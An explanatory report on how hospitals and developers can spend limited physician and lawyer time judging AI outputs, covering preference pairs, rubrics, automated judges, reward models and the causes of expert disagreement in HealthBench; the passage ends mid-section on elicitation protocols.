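# Making the Most of Scarce Expert Time When Overseeing Specialist AI Systems

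## Where specialist judgments are needed and what a budget must decide

Specialist oversight of AI is the practice of having qualified people, such as physicians or lawyers, judge what an AI system produces in their own field. Almost anyone can judge whether a reply is polite, but it takes a physician to judge whether a reply about chest pain sends the right people to hospital. Physicians are scarce and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. The basic unit is the specialist judgment, which is one answer by one qualified person about one case, such as whether an AI reply meets a clinical standard. The budget is the total number of judgments, or hours, that a developer, hospital or regulator can pay for.

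Specialists are now being recruited and paid to help train AI systems. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) advertised up to $120 an hour in January 2026. The largest laboratories use hundreds of experts or more. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that over 1,000 physicians had helped Meta compile a clinical training dataset, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the company's network at more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses. A hospital or university group has nothing like that many experts, so it must decide much more carefully how to use each hour of their time.

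### Training, testing and review

Developers use specialist judgments first as a training signal, the material from which a system learns. A specialist can write a demonstration, which is a model answer for the system to imitate, or judge a preference pair by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. A third form is the rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. These judgments can take much longer than one might expect. The ten licensed physicians who worked on *ProMedical* (2026) needed about 30 minutes for each preference pair because they also checked both answers against a detailed rubric. They received $4 a pair, or roughly $8 an hour, a fifteenth of the top rate in the radiology advertisement.

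The second use of specialist judgments is to test a model before release. OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had a separate panel of physicians compare those replies with its models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the newest model's replies above those the physicians had written. Other tests put the specialists' work in a reusable form, such as HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. These tests take a long time to build. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, so the writing alone took at least 20,000 physician-hours.

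Specialists also review systems in use, which takes their time for as long as the system runs. In Utah, the company Doctronic is running a pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes three phases. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are safe, physicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and later they review only a random sample. The first phase covers 250 patients and the second the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems.

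Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Published accounts of the second phase differ tenfold in how many decisions physicians must review. Healthesystems describes physicians reviewing every decision, while Fierce Healthcare describes them reviewing a 10% sample. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

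Some designs require an expert to review every case for as long as the system is in use. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes one in which the AI system takes the patient's history but may not give individual advice. A primary care physician then reads the case, edits the proposed diagnosis and plan, and authorises their release.

Judgments collected for one of these purposes may serve another badly. A developer who wants to improve a system will readily spend the budget on having specialists judge its most doubtful replies. Those replies would make a poor test, because their failure rate is not a reliable estimate of the system's overall failure rate unless the analyst corrects for how they were picked.

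### Reward models and automated judges

Preference pairs do their work through a reward model, a network that assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The standard recipe, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, set out, uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

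$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. In a second stage, the language model learns to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The formula doesn't account for who made each judgment. Suppose six physicians split four to two over a pair. Training pushes the reward gap towards 0.69, the value at which the formula gives the majority's choice a two-in-three chance of being preferred, whether two physicians misread the question or medical opinion is divided. Anyone who wants to distinguish these cases has to do so before the judgments reach the reward model.

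An automated judge is a model that grades another model's output in place of a person. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) show how such a judge can apply specialists' work to many more outputs. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 clinical cases, with each criterion weighted by importance. A language model then scored how fully each note from an AI documentation tool met each criterion, and took the weighted average. A note that fully meets criteria with weights 5 and 3 but misses one with weight 2 scores 80%. To test each rubric before accepting it, the researchers used the notes that its writer had picked as the best and worst of several. Over three runs, the best note's lowest score had to exceed the worst note's highest score. The automated judge could then grade seven successive versions of the tool, covering more than 216,000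 note-rubric pairs, without a clinician reading each result.

Automated judges are attractive because they are fast. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the main automated judge made about 7,300 judgments an hour on one graphics processor. It made 18 judgments per response on the main test sets, which works out to about 400 responses an hour. A physician who needs five minutes per response would judge 12 in that time. The physicians' work on the project, creating and reviewing 80 cases, took about 80 hours and cost about 860,000 yen.

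### Two traditions of economising on experts

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm picks the cases that a person labels next. It goes back to work in theoretical computer science in the 1980s, notably Dana Angluin's, on what a learner can gain by making queries instead of just receiving examples. In 1994 David Lewis and William Gale applied the idea to sorting documents, sending a human reader the documents about which their classifier was least certain. The usual procedure is a loop: train on a few labelled cases, estimate how uncertain the model is about the rest, collect labels where they look most useful, and train again. Melikidze and colleagues ran such a loop for preference pairs, and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A large language model supplied those labels, so the result is not direct evidence about physicians,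 who tire and contradict each other.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) defines structured expert elicitation as extracting what experts know about an uncertain quantity and expressing it as probability distributions, under a protocol that the organisers fix beforehand. The practice grew out of the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s for military forecasting, and later studies of nuclear reactor risk, where engineers needed probabilities for accidents that had hardly ever happened. The paper compares five protocols in healthcare, including Cooke's classical method, which scores experts on questions with known answers. One example used only three experts, all melanoma specialists, who estimated how many patients with an advanced form of the disease would develop certain metastases.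 They answered alone, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and answered again, after which the organisers averaged the results.

Research on active learning focuses on choosing cases and mostly treats the people who label them as interchangeable. Research on elicitation focuses on the people and takes the questions, usually a short list, as given, so each field has done rather little work on the part the other studies.

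They also share some vocabulary, which causes confusion. A person is calibrated if their stated probabilities come true at the stated rate. Nine in ten of the statements to which a physician gives a 90% probability should be true, and nine in ten of the ranges the physician calls 90% certain should contain the real value. A model's confidence is calibrated in the same arithmetical sense. If a classifier gives each of 500 replies an 80% chance of meeting the clinical standard, about 400 of them should meet it. To score a physician, the organiser needs a reference answer established independently of the panel, for example by biopsy or by waiting for the outcome. But people who check a model often have only the specialists' labels to check it against, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to a panel that is wrong.

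"Disagreement" can refer to models or to specialists. Model disagreement is the spread of predictions among several models, or several versions of one model, on the same case. Melikidze and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation across a set of small networks that all predicted the same reward. Specialist disagreement means differing judgments by qualified people. Shah and colleagues found much of it when they ranked the same notes by two clinicians' rubrics. In the later experiments, the rankings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

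Disagreement among models doesn't reliably indicate disagreement among specialists, or the reverse. Several models may split over a reply about a rare drug because none of them saw many such replies in training, even though any six physicians would approve it at once. One physician's judgment may be enough in that case. The models may also all be confident about a reply on which physicians divide evenly. A single physician's judgment is then close to a coin toss, but it can be mistaken for a settled answer.

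### A budget of 720 judgments

A hospital might have 20,000 AI-written replies to patients' questions and six physicians who can each give ten hours to judging them. If one judgment takes five minutes, the physicians can make 720 judgments in their 60 hours. Reading every reply once would take 1,667 hours. At the advertised radiology rate of $120 an hour, the 60 hours would cost $7,200.

Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, put a problem of this kind into symbols. Let $c(q,e)$ be the cost of having expert $e$ answer question $q$, let $B$ be the budget, and let $F(\theta_S)$ be the performance of a model after training on a set $S$ of question-expert pairs. The task is to find

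$$\max_{S} F(\theta_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(q,e)\in S} c(q,e) \le B.$$

This is a useful way to see that the choice of case and the choice of person draw on the same money. It leaves out a good deal, though. Wu and colleagues give each question they select to exactly one expert, so they never have to decide how many opinions to buy or what to do when opinions conflict, and they take the form of the question as settled. The hospital has to decide all of it:

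1. What to ask. Five minutes is plausible for a yes-or-no verdict on a short reply. At *ProMedical*'s 30 minutes a pair the budget shrinks to 120 judgments, and at the pace of *ClinConsensus* it would pay for writing somewhere between three and seven test cases.
2. Which cases to show. At best the physicians see 3.6% of the pool. The hospital can draw that share at random or use query selection, which means picking the cases by some rule, such as model disagreement.
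3. Which specialists to rely on. Finding out who judges well costs judgments too. Ten seed questions, whose reference answers the organiser knows and the physicians do not, would use up 60 of the 720 if all six physicians answered them at the usual pace.
4. How many specialists should judge each case. The budget covers 720 replies once, 240 replies three times, or 120 replies with all six physicians on each.
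5. How to combine the answers. A majority vote costs nothing extra, and neither does an average, with equal weights or with performance weights that follow each physician's score on the seed questions. A discussion does: one hour with all six in the room costs as much as 72 judgments.

Real projects mix these options. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), nine physicians each judged a shared core of 200 items, and two physicians judged each of the other 3,600. Two people can tie, so the organisers kept a tenth physician for items where the first two left any answer without a majority. This adds little work if ties are rare, but the tenth physician becomes a bottleneck if they are common. The right number of judges per case therefore depends on how often qualified people disagree and whether another opinion could settle the matter.

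## Why specialists disagree about the same AI answer

Much of the evidence on how often physicians disagree about AI replies comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Language models wrote most of its 5,000 conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that they worked on it for 11 months. The system under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader scores it against a rubric for that conversation.

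*ClinConsensus* reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader only decides whether the reply meets it. Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 5 for recommending an antibiotic. A reply that recommends both the ambulance and the antibiotic but doesn't ask about other symptoms gets 2 of a possible 10 points, or 20%.

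Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to just one conversation each. Another 34, the consensus criteria, recur across many conversations and make up about 14% of the criteria in the set. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes how OpenAI attached a consensus criterion to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians found it relevant. To check the grader, a model called GPT-4.1, OpenAI also had physicians grade replies on the consensus criteria, usually with two physicians on each. This produced a large public record of physicians judging the same thing.

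### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one AI reply judged on one criterion. The physicians split over 22.5% of the cases. That rate is higher than it may sound, because the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would split over only 35% of cases.

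Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The HealthBench physicians scored a little under 0.4. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* averaged 0.61 when they judged whether AI answers were correct. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) found 0.59 between pairs of experts who graded AI answers in law and finance. Part of the gap may come from the criteria. Experts wrote each PRBench criterion for a single task and had to make it objective, while a HealthBench consensus criterion has to fit many conversations. The 22.5% rate of disagreement among physicians may therefore not hold for a rubric written for one case.

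GPT-4.1 seemed to do well when its grading was checked against physicians' grading. It scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" marks, so a grader can't score well by always marking "met". Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though that is a fairly low standard.

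Borgohain and Mariathas then used a mixed model, a regression that divides the variation in a set of marks among its possible sources:

$$y_{pcr} = \mu + a_p + b_c + \varepsilon_{pcr}$$

Here $y_{pcr}$ is 1 if physician $p$ marks criterion $c$ as met by reply $r$, and 0 if not. The average mark is $\mu$, about 0.76. The term $a_p$ is how far physician $p$ tends to mark above or below that average, $b_c$ is the same for the criterion, and $\varepsilon_{pcr}$ is whatever remains. The model estimates how much each term varies:

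| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, at case level | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A typical physician's pass rate lies about 7 percentage points from the average, and a typical criterion's about 17 points (the square roots of these variances).

The 81.8% includes variation that physicians agree on, so it is not the share of their disagreement that comes from the case. The formula has no term for the reply itself, so a bad reply that every physician fails also adds to the remainder. The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half that rate, 0.11, or about 61% of the total. The other 39% is differences between cases on which physicians agree. Criteria account for at most 15.8 of those 39 points, so at least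 23 of the 81.8 points reflect agreement about which replies are good and bad.

The main finding holds after this correction. Physicians' general leniency accounts for 0.0043 of the 0.11, or about 4% of the actual disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of splits fell by only 0.06 percentage points. In a separate model of the splits, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, so a few contentious criteria do not cause most of the disagreement either.

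About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every split is one against one, and these figures can't show whether one physician made a slip or the profession is divided. The physician share also measures leniency, not accuracy. The model can't distinguish between two physicians who each pass 77% of replies, even if one fails the dangerous replies and the other fails harmless ones. To tell them apart, an organiser needs reference answers, which seed questions provide.

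### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separated several kinds of unwanted variation in professional judgment. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applied their scheme to 14 studies of doctors' decisions. One kind, level noise, is variation in people's average judgments, as when one physician fails 30% of replies and a colleague fails 15%. The 2.4% in HealthBench is level noise.

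Pattern noise is variation in how individuals react to particular cases. Two physicians may fail the same share of replies overall, but one may be strict about antibiotics and the other about chest pain. Occasion noise, which Kahneman and his co-authors class as a temporary form of pattern noise, comes from circumstances such as fatigue. A physician may fail a reply at the end of a shift that they would have passed in the morning.

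An organiser who knows which kind of noise is causing the disagreement can save money. Level noise is the cheapest to correct, because the organiser can see each physician's pass rate and adjust for it. Reducing pattern noise requires more physicians. Occasion noise would shrink even if the same physician judged the reply again on another day.

HealthBench shows some sign of pattern noise, meaning that physicians differ in which criteria they judge strictly and which leniently. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this to their model, about half of the variation attributed to the criterion moved to the new term. That would be roughly 8% of the total variation, more than three times the share for general leniency.

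Level noise can be far larger than it is in HealthBench. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had first attended a 90-minute session to align their marking. Only 9% to 30% of the variation in marks, depending on the scale, reflected real differences between replies. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 and averaged 1.7 points below a colleague. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

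Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement wouldn't resolve such differences, because they reflect different views of what AI should do. Their argument is convincing for the specialists' views, but less so for the marks they gave. If the form had asked separately whether the reply identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended professional help, the two psychiatrists would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much each point should count, but the organiser would have known what the disagreement was about.

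Nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench is occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. In studies that did repeat cases, doctors often contradicted themselves. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. For breast biopsies, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a concordance of 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells that are not cancer. When pathologists saw the same atypia slides again, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In both fields, much of the apparent disagreement between experts would occur even if the same expert made both diagnoses.

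The hospital with six physicians and 720 judgments could measure how often its physicians reverse themselves. If each physician judged ten replies a second time some weeks later, without being told, the repeats would take 60 judgments. That is too few for a precise rate, but it could distinguish a reversal rate of 5% from one of 25%.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take and gives no other details. One physician pictures a healthy adult and passes an AI reply that says yes. Another thinks of patients with kidney disease and fails it. Their disagreement comes from reducible uncertainty, which more information or a clearer question would remove. Specialists can also disagree because of irreducible uncertainty, where the medicine itself is ambiguous, such as when the evidence doesn't show which of two treatments is better.

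Physicians had already tagged some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, in a process separate from the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas used these tags to compare 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to none (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
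| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Odds are the share of cases on which physicians split divided by the share on which they didn't, so an odds ratio of 2.55 here means splits were about twice as common. A different set of tags showed a difference in the same direction. Physicians split on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases where it had enough.

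Surprisingly, real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good reply should include a caveat about mixed evidence. The interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

Reducible uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether a case split, so Borgohain and Mariathas regard most of the disagreement as structural. But the 3.4% measures how well the tag predicts individual splits, and the effect on the total could be considerably larger. Cases with reducible uncertainty made up 40% of the tagged set. If they had split only as often as cases with no uncertainty, the overall split rate would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, a reduction of nearly a third.

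This is a best case because it assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits. No one tested this by supplying the information and having the replies graded again. The groups may also differ in other ways, including which consensus criteria the physicians applied to them.

A small study in law suggests that gaps in the marking instructions can have a similar effect. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes three examiners who marked 15 Thai bar exam essays. Their agreement was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading rule was explicit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is large, but the exact figures are unreliable with so few essays.

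### Predicting which replies will divide physicians

If organisers could predict which replies physicians would disagree about, they could get second opinions on those replies alone. Researchers score such predictions by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen reply that physicians disagreed about above a randomly chosen one on which they all agreed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

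Borgohain and Mariathas scored only 0.58 when predicting disagreement from surface features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, did no better than guessing, at 0.485. Medical specialty didn't help much either, since none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad replies than about middling ones, but the measure of quality came from the same physicians' marks, so an organiser would have to collect those marks before using it.

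Earlier work on medical images did much better. Raghu and colleagues used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They first gave each photograph a disagreement score, the probability that two grades drawn at random from those it had received would differ:

$$U = 1 - \sum_{l} \hat{p}_l^{\,2}$$

where $\hat{p}_l$ is the share of doctors who chose grade $l$. If two doctors choose "moderate" and one chooses "mild", the score is $1 - (4/9 + 1/9)$, or 44%. They then trained a network to predict from the photograph alone whether disagreement would be high, and it reached an AUC of 0.78.

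The retinal task was easier in some respects, because doctors answered the same question about every photograph and could often see in the image what made it hard to grade. In HealthBench, the difficulty may be in how one sentence of a reply relates to one criterion. Raghu and colleagues also trained their network for the task on a large set of images, while Borgohain and Mariathas fed general-purpose embeddings to a simple classifier. A model trained specifically on physicians' disagreements about text might beat 0.58, but for now an organiser shouldn't count on software to pick out the replies that need a second physician.

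### Repairing the question before buying more judgments

Predicting disagreement is harder than spotting missing context, which an organiser can address. Before the hospital sends replies to its physicians, someone should check whether each patient's question leaves out facts that the verdict depends on, such as age, pregnancy or current medication.

The hospital can test how the AI system handles incomplete questions by telling the physicians exactly what information the system had, and whether a reply that asks for the missing fact counts as adequate. It can instead test the medical advice itself by adding the missing facts to the question, having the system answer again and judging the new reply. Giving the missing facts only to the physicians would be a mistake, because the system wrote its reply without those facts. The hospital should keep incomplete questions in a test of the system,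 since real patients often leave things out.

The repair saves physicians a modest amount of time. Suppose two physicians judge each of 360 replies, and 40% of the questions, or 144, lack context. At HealthBench's rates, the physicians would disagree on about 40 of the replies to those questions before the repair and 19 after it. If a third physician settles each disagreement, the repair saves 21 judgments, or a little under two hours. A physician who spent more than 45 seconds checking each of the 144 questions would use up that saving, so a nurse or a trained administrator should do most of the checking.

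The repair also makes the remaining judgments more useful. Without it, a third physician in the ibuprofen example would break the tie by picturing either a healthy adult or a patient with kidney disease, and the hospital would still not know whether the reply was safe for the person who asked.

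## What to ask a specialist and how to ask it

Once a question includes the facts that the verdict depends on, the organiser has to choose the form of the answer. A physician can mark a criterion as met or not met, choose the better of two replies, give a score, state a probability, correct the reply in writing, or write a rubric for others to apply. Some take two minutes and others take hours, and only some produce anything the organiser can reuse.

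### Marks, scores and pairs

Specialists often use the steps of a five-point scale inconsistently, so it may add less information over a yes-or-no question than it seems to. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists scored medical teaching material prepared by an AI system. When they rated the system's choice of keywords, they agreed exactly 41% of the time and to within one point 80% of the time.

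The organiser can replace the score with several narrower yes-or-no questions. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Metwally and McDuff, Google, 2025) tested this on diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Both experts and non-experts agreed more often on the yes-or-no questions than on scores, and took about half the time. A developer can also see from the answers which part of a reply to fix. But each answer applies to only one reply, so it loses most of its value when the system changes.

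Choosing the better of two answers can be faster than scoring each one against a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 51 lawyers drafts for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. A language model wrote the drafts, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers scored drafts against a rubric for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.73. The lawyers preferred the draft meant to be better in 67% of comparisons, but their rubric scores ranked it higher only 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

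When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task, the gap looked much wider. The resulting order correlated with the intended one at 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. But the 0.91 depends on having about 17 lawyers judge each comparison, which few projects can afford. The 67% figure is more relevant for a project with one judge per pair.

Length accounts for part of the result. The better drafts tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker drafts to be longer than the better ones and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better drafts. If that share applied throughout, lawyers would have picked the better of two equally long drafts about 56% of the time, close to what the rubrics achieved. Longer legal work may really be better, since it can cover more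 exceptions. Still, the evidence is stronger for the time saved than for the gain in accuracy.

The saving shrinks as the number of answers grows. At these rates, scoring six drafts takes a little under half an hour, and so does comparing all 15 pairs among them. With ten drafts, scoring would take 47 minutes and comparing all 45 pairs would take 86, although an organiser could compare only some of the pairs. There may be no saving on very simple tasks. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference for image captions, which took about ten seconds each to rate. Comparing pairs may still improve consistency. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts on painting agreed with each other more when they compared works than when they scored them.

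A preference pair doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. If both replies tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, the physician will still mark one as better.

Who judges the pair also matters. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians relabel 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. Ordinary users had already judged each pair. All three physicians agreed on 55% of the pairs, so any two agreed on about 70%. Individual physicians matched the original users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, so the users' labels were informative but clearly weaker than a second physician's.

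### Probabilities and written corrections

A physician who marks one reply as better may be almost certain or nearly indifferent. The organiser can ask for a probability $p$ as well. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that trains on this probability aims for a reward gap of

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a physician is 70% sure, the target gap is 0.85, and if she is 95% sure, it is 2.94. If physicians state only which answer they prefer, training treats both as certain and pushes the gap upwards without limit. Asking for a percentage helps only if physicians' percentages are roughly right, which the organiser can check with seed questions.

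A range is useful when a specialist is estimating a quantity, such as how many of 1,000 patients who follow a piece of advice will need hospital care. If a physician answers "between 2 and 40, most likely 10", the organiser knows not to rely heavily on the 10. The hospital can use the estimate in its risk calculations until it has real data. A range adds little when the specialist is judging whether a single reply meets the standard, because the answer is yes or no.

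A written correction shows the system what it should have said, but it takes longer. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts needed about 20 minutes to annotate one health claim from start to finish. *PLawBench* (2026) reports that each legal test item took an average of three hours, including writing the question and its reference answer.

Software can do some of the specialist's writing. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), clinicians commented on draft test cases, a software agent proposed edits, and the clinicians approved or rejected each edit. A developer can reuse a finished correction as a training demonstration. A model can also turn a good answer into a rubric, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did for questions in medicine and science.

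### Rubrics as reusable hours

Writing a rubric takes a specialist longer than giving a verdict, but the specialist doesn't have to come back each time the system changes. The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' project spent 919 hours and produced about 3,100 rubrics that passed the researchers' test. That is 17.7 minutes each, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The project used only 1,646 of them, so each rubric in use took about 34 minutes. Each was used to grade ten notes from each of seven versions of the tool, which works out to 29 seconds of clinicians' time per note.

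Other rubrics take far more time or money, depending on how much the specialist has to invent and how many colleagues check the work. *JHealthBench-L* allotted an hour to each case, with 30 minutes for writing and 15 for each of two reviewers. *LexRubric* (2026) used three experts for each legal question and paid each of them $44 to $74, or $132 to $221 in total for a reference answer and about 19 criteria. In *ProfBench* (2025), specialists took 10 to 20 hours to devise a task, write 15 to 60 criteria and mark three answers.

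Rubrics can also guide training. The system writes several answers to a question, an automated judge scores each against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Lyu and colleagues tested how much physicians add to this process. A language model drafted a rubric for each of their 7,034 questions, one physician suggested changes, and a second checked them. The two physicians agreed on three-quarters of the rubrics at the first attempt.

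The work took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. If that total includes the three preference labels as well as the reviews, the physicians spent only about a minute on each step. Other projects shouldn't plan on that pace.

The researchers then condensed the recurring criteria into 119 general principles, such as being explicit about the limits of advice given without an examination. For each new question, a model picked the relevant principles and turned them into a rubric without a physician's help. The table shows how the same small language model performed after training on each kind of rubric. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and the last column shows results on a separate medical test.

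| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Built from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Built from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard came with the model's drafts, but those drafts already drew on physicians' judgments because the model had seen which answer the three physicians preferred. The case for having physicians revise every rubric by hand is mixed, since their revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench overall but lost 3.6 on safety and ethics. Reusing the physicians' work looks more promising, because the principles did about as well as the revised rubrics on HealthBench and extended that work to more than twice as many new questions.

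It is less clear whether a specialist needs to write the rubric. Shah and colleagues paid about $0.02 for each model-written rubric. In their later experiments, the rankings of notes from these rubrics matched those from a clinician's rubric about as closely as the rankings from a second clinician's rubric did. On general tasks, however, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that automated judges picked the better of two answers 22 to 28 percentage points more often with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves.

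The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Shah and colleagues were checking whether a note matched a transcript, so the rubric-writing model had most of the information it needed. (Their employer also makes the tool and paid the clinicians.) RubricBench includes difficult pairs by design, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. In one, a user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and calculated the result. A model that made the same mistake in medicine would reward a reply that says ibuprofen is safe without asking about kidney disease.

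In RubricBench, one judge was right 58% of the time with its own rubric, 75% with two human criteria and 85% with eight. Since the first two criteria produced most of the gain, a hospital could let a model draft the routine criteria and ask physicians for the two or three requirements that the patient's question leaves unstated.

Someone also has to check that the judge applies the rubric properly. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a rubric raised an automated judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63, which still leaves plenty of error. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that gave credit for information an answer didn't contain.

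At the measured rates, the hospital's 60 physician-hours would buy very different numbers of judgments. The figures come from different fields and longer documents, so they are only a rough guide:

| Form of judgment | Minutes each | Number in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, legal drafts | 1.9 | 1,875 |
| Score against an existing rubric, legal drafts | 4.7 | 761 |
| Rubric for one clinical case | 17.7 | 203 |
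| Full annotation of a health claim | 20 | 180 |
| Rubric with two reviews | 60 | 60 |
| Legal question with reference answer | 180 | 20 |

A rubric for a single case is useful when the hospital tests successive versions of the system on that case, but it is little help in assessing 20,000 replies to different patients. For those replies, the physicians would do better to write criteria for common types of question, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

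### Four protocols for questioning a group

Soares and colleagues compared elicitation protocols as a task force of the health economics society ISPOR. The four below all begin with experts answering alone and differ mainly in the steps that follow.

In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, a facilitator first collects estimates from each expert individually. The experts then meet, usually in person, and discuss why their estimates differ. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The group then settles on one probability distribution. One team used SHELF to estimate how long patients with multiple myeloma would survive after a new cell therapy, beyond the period the trial covered.

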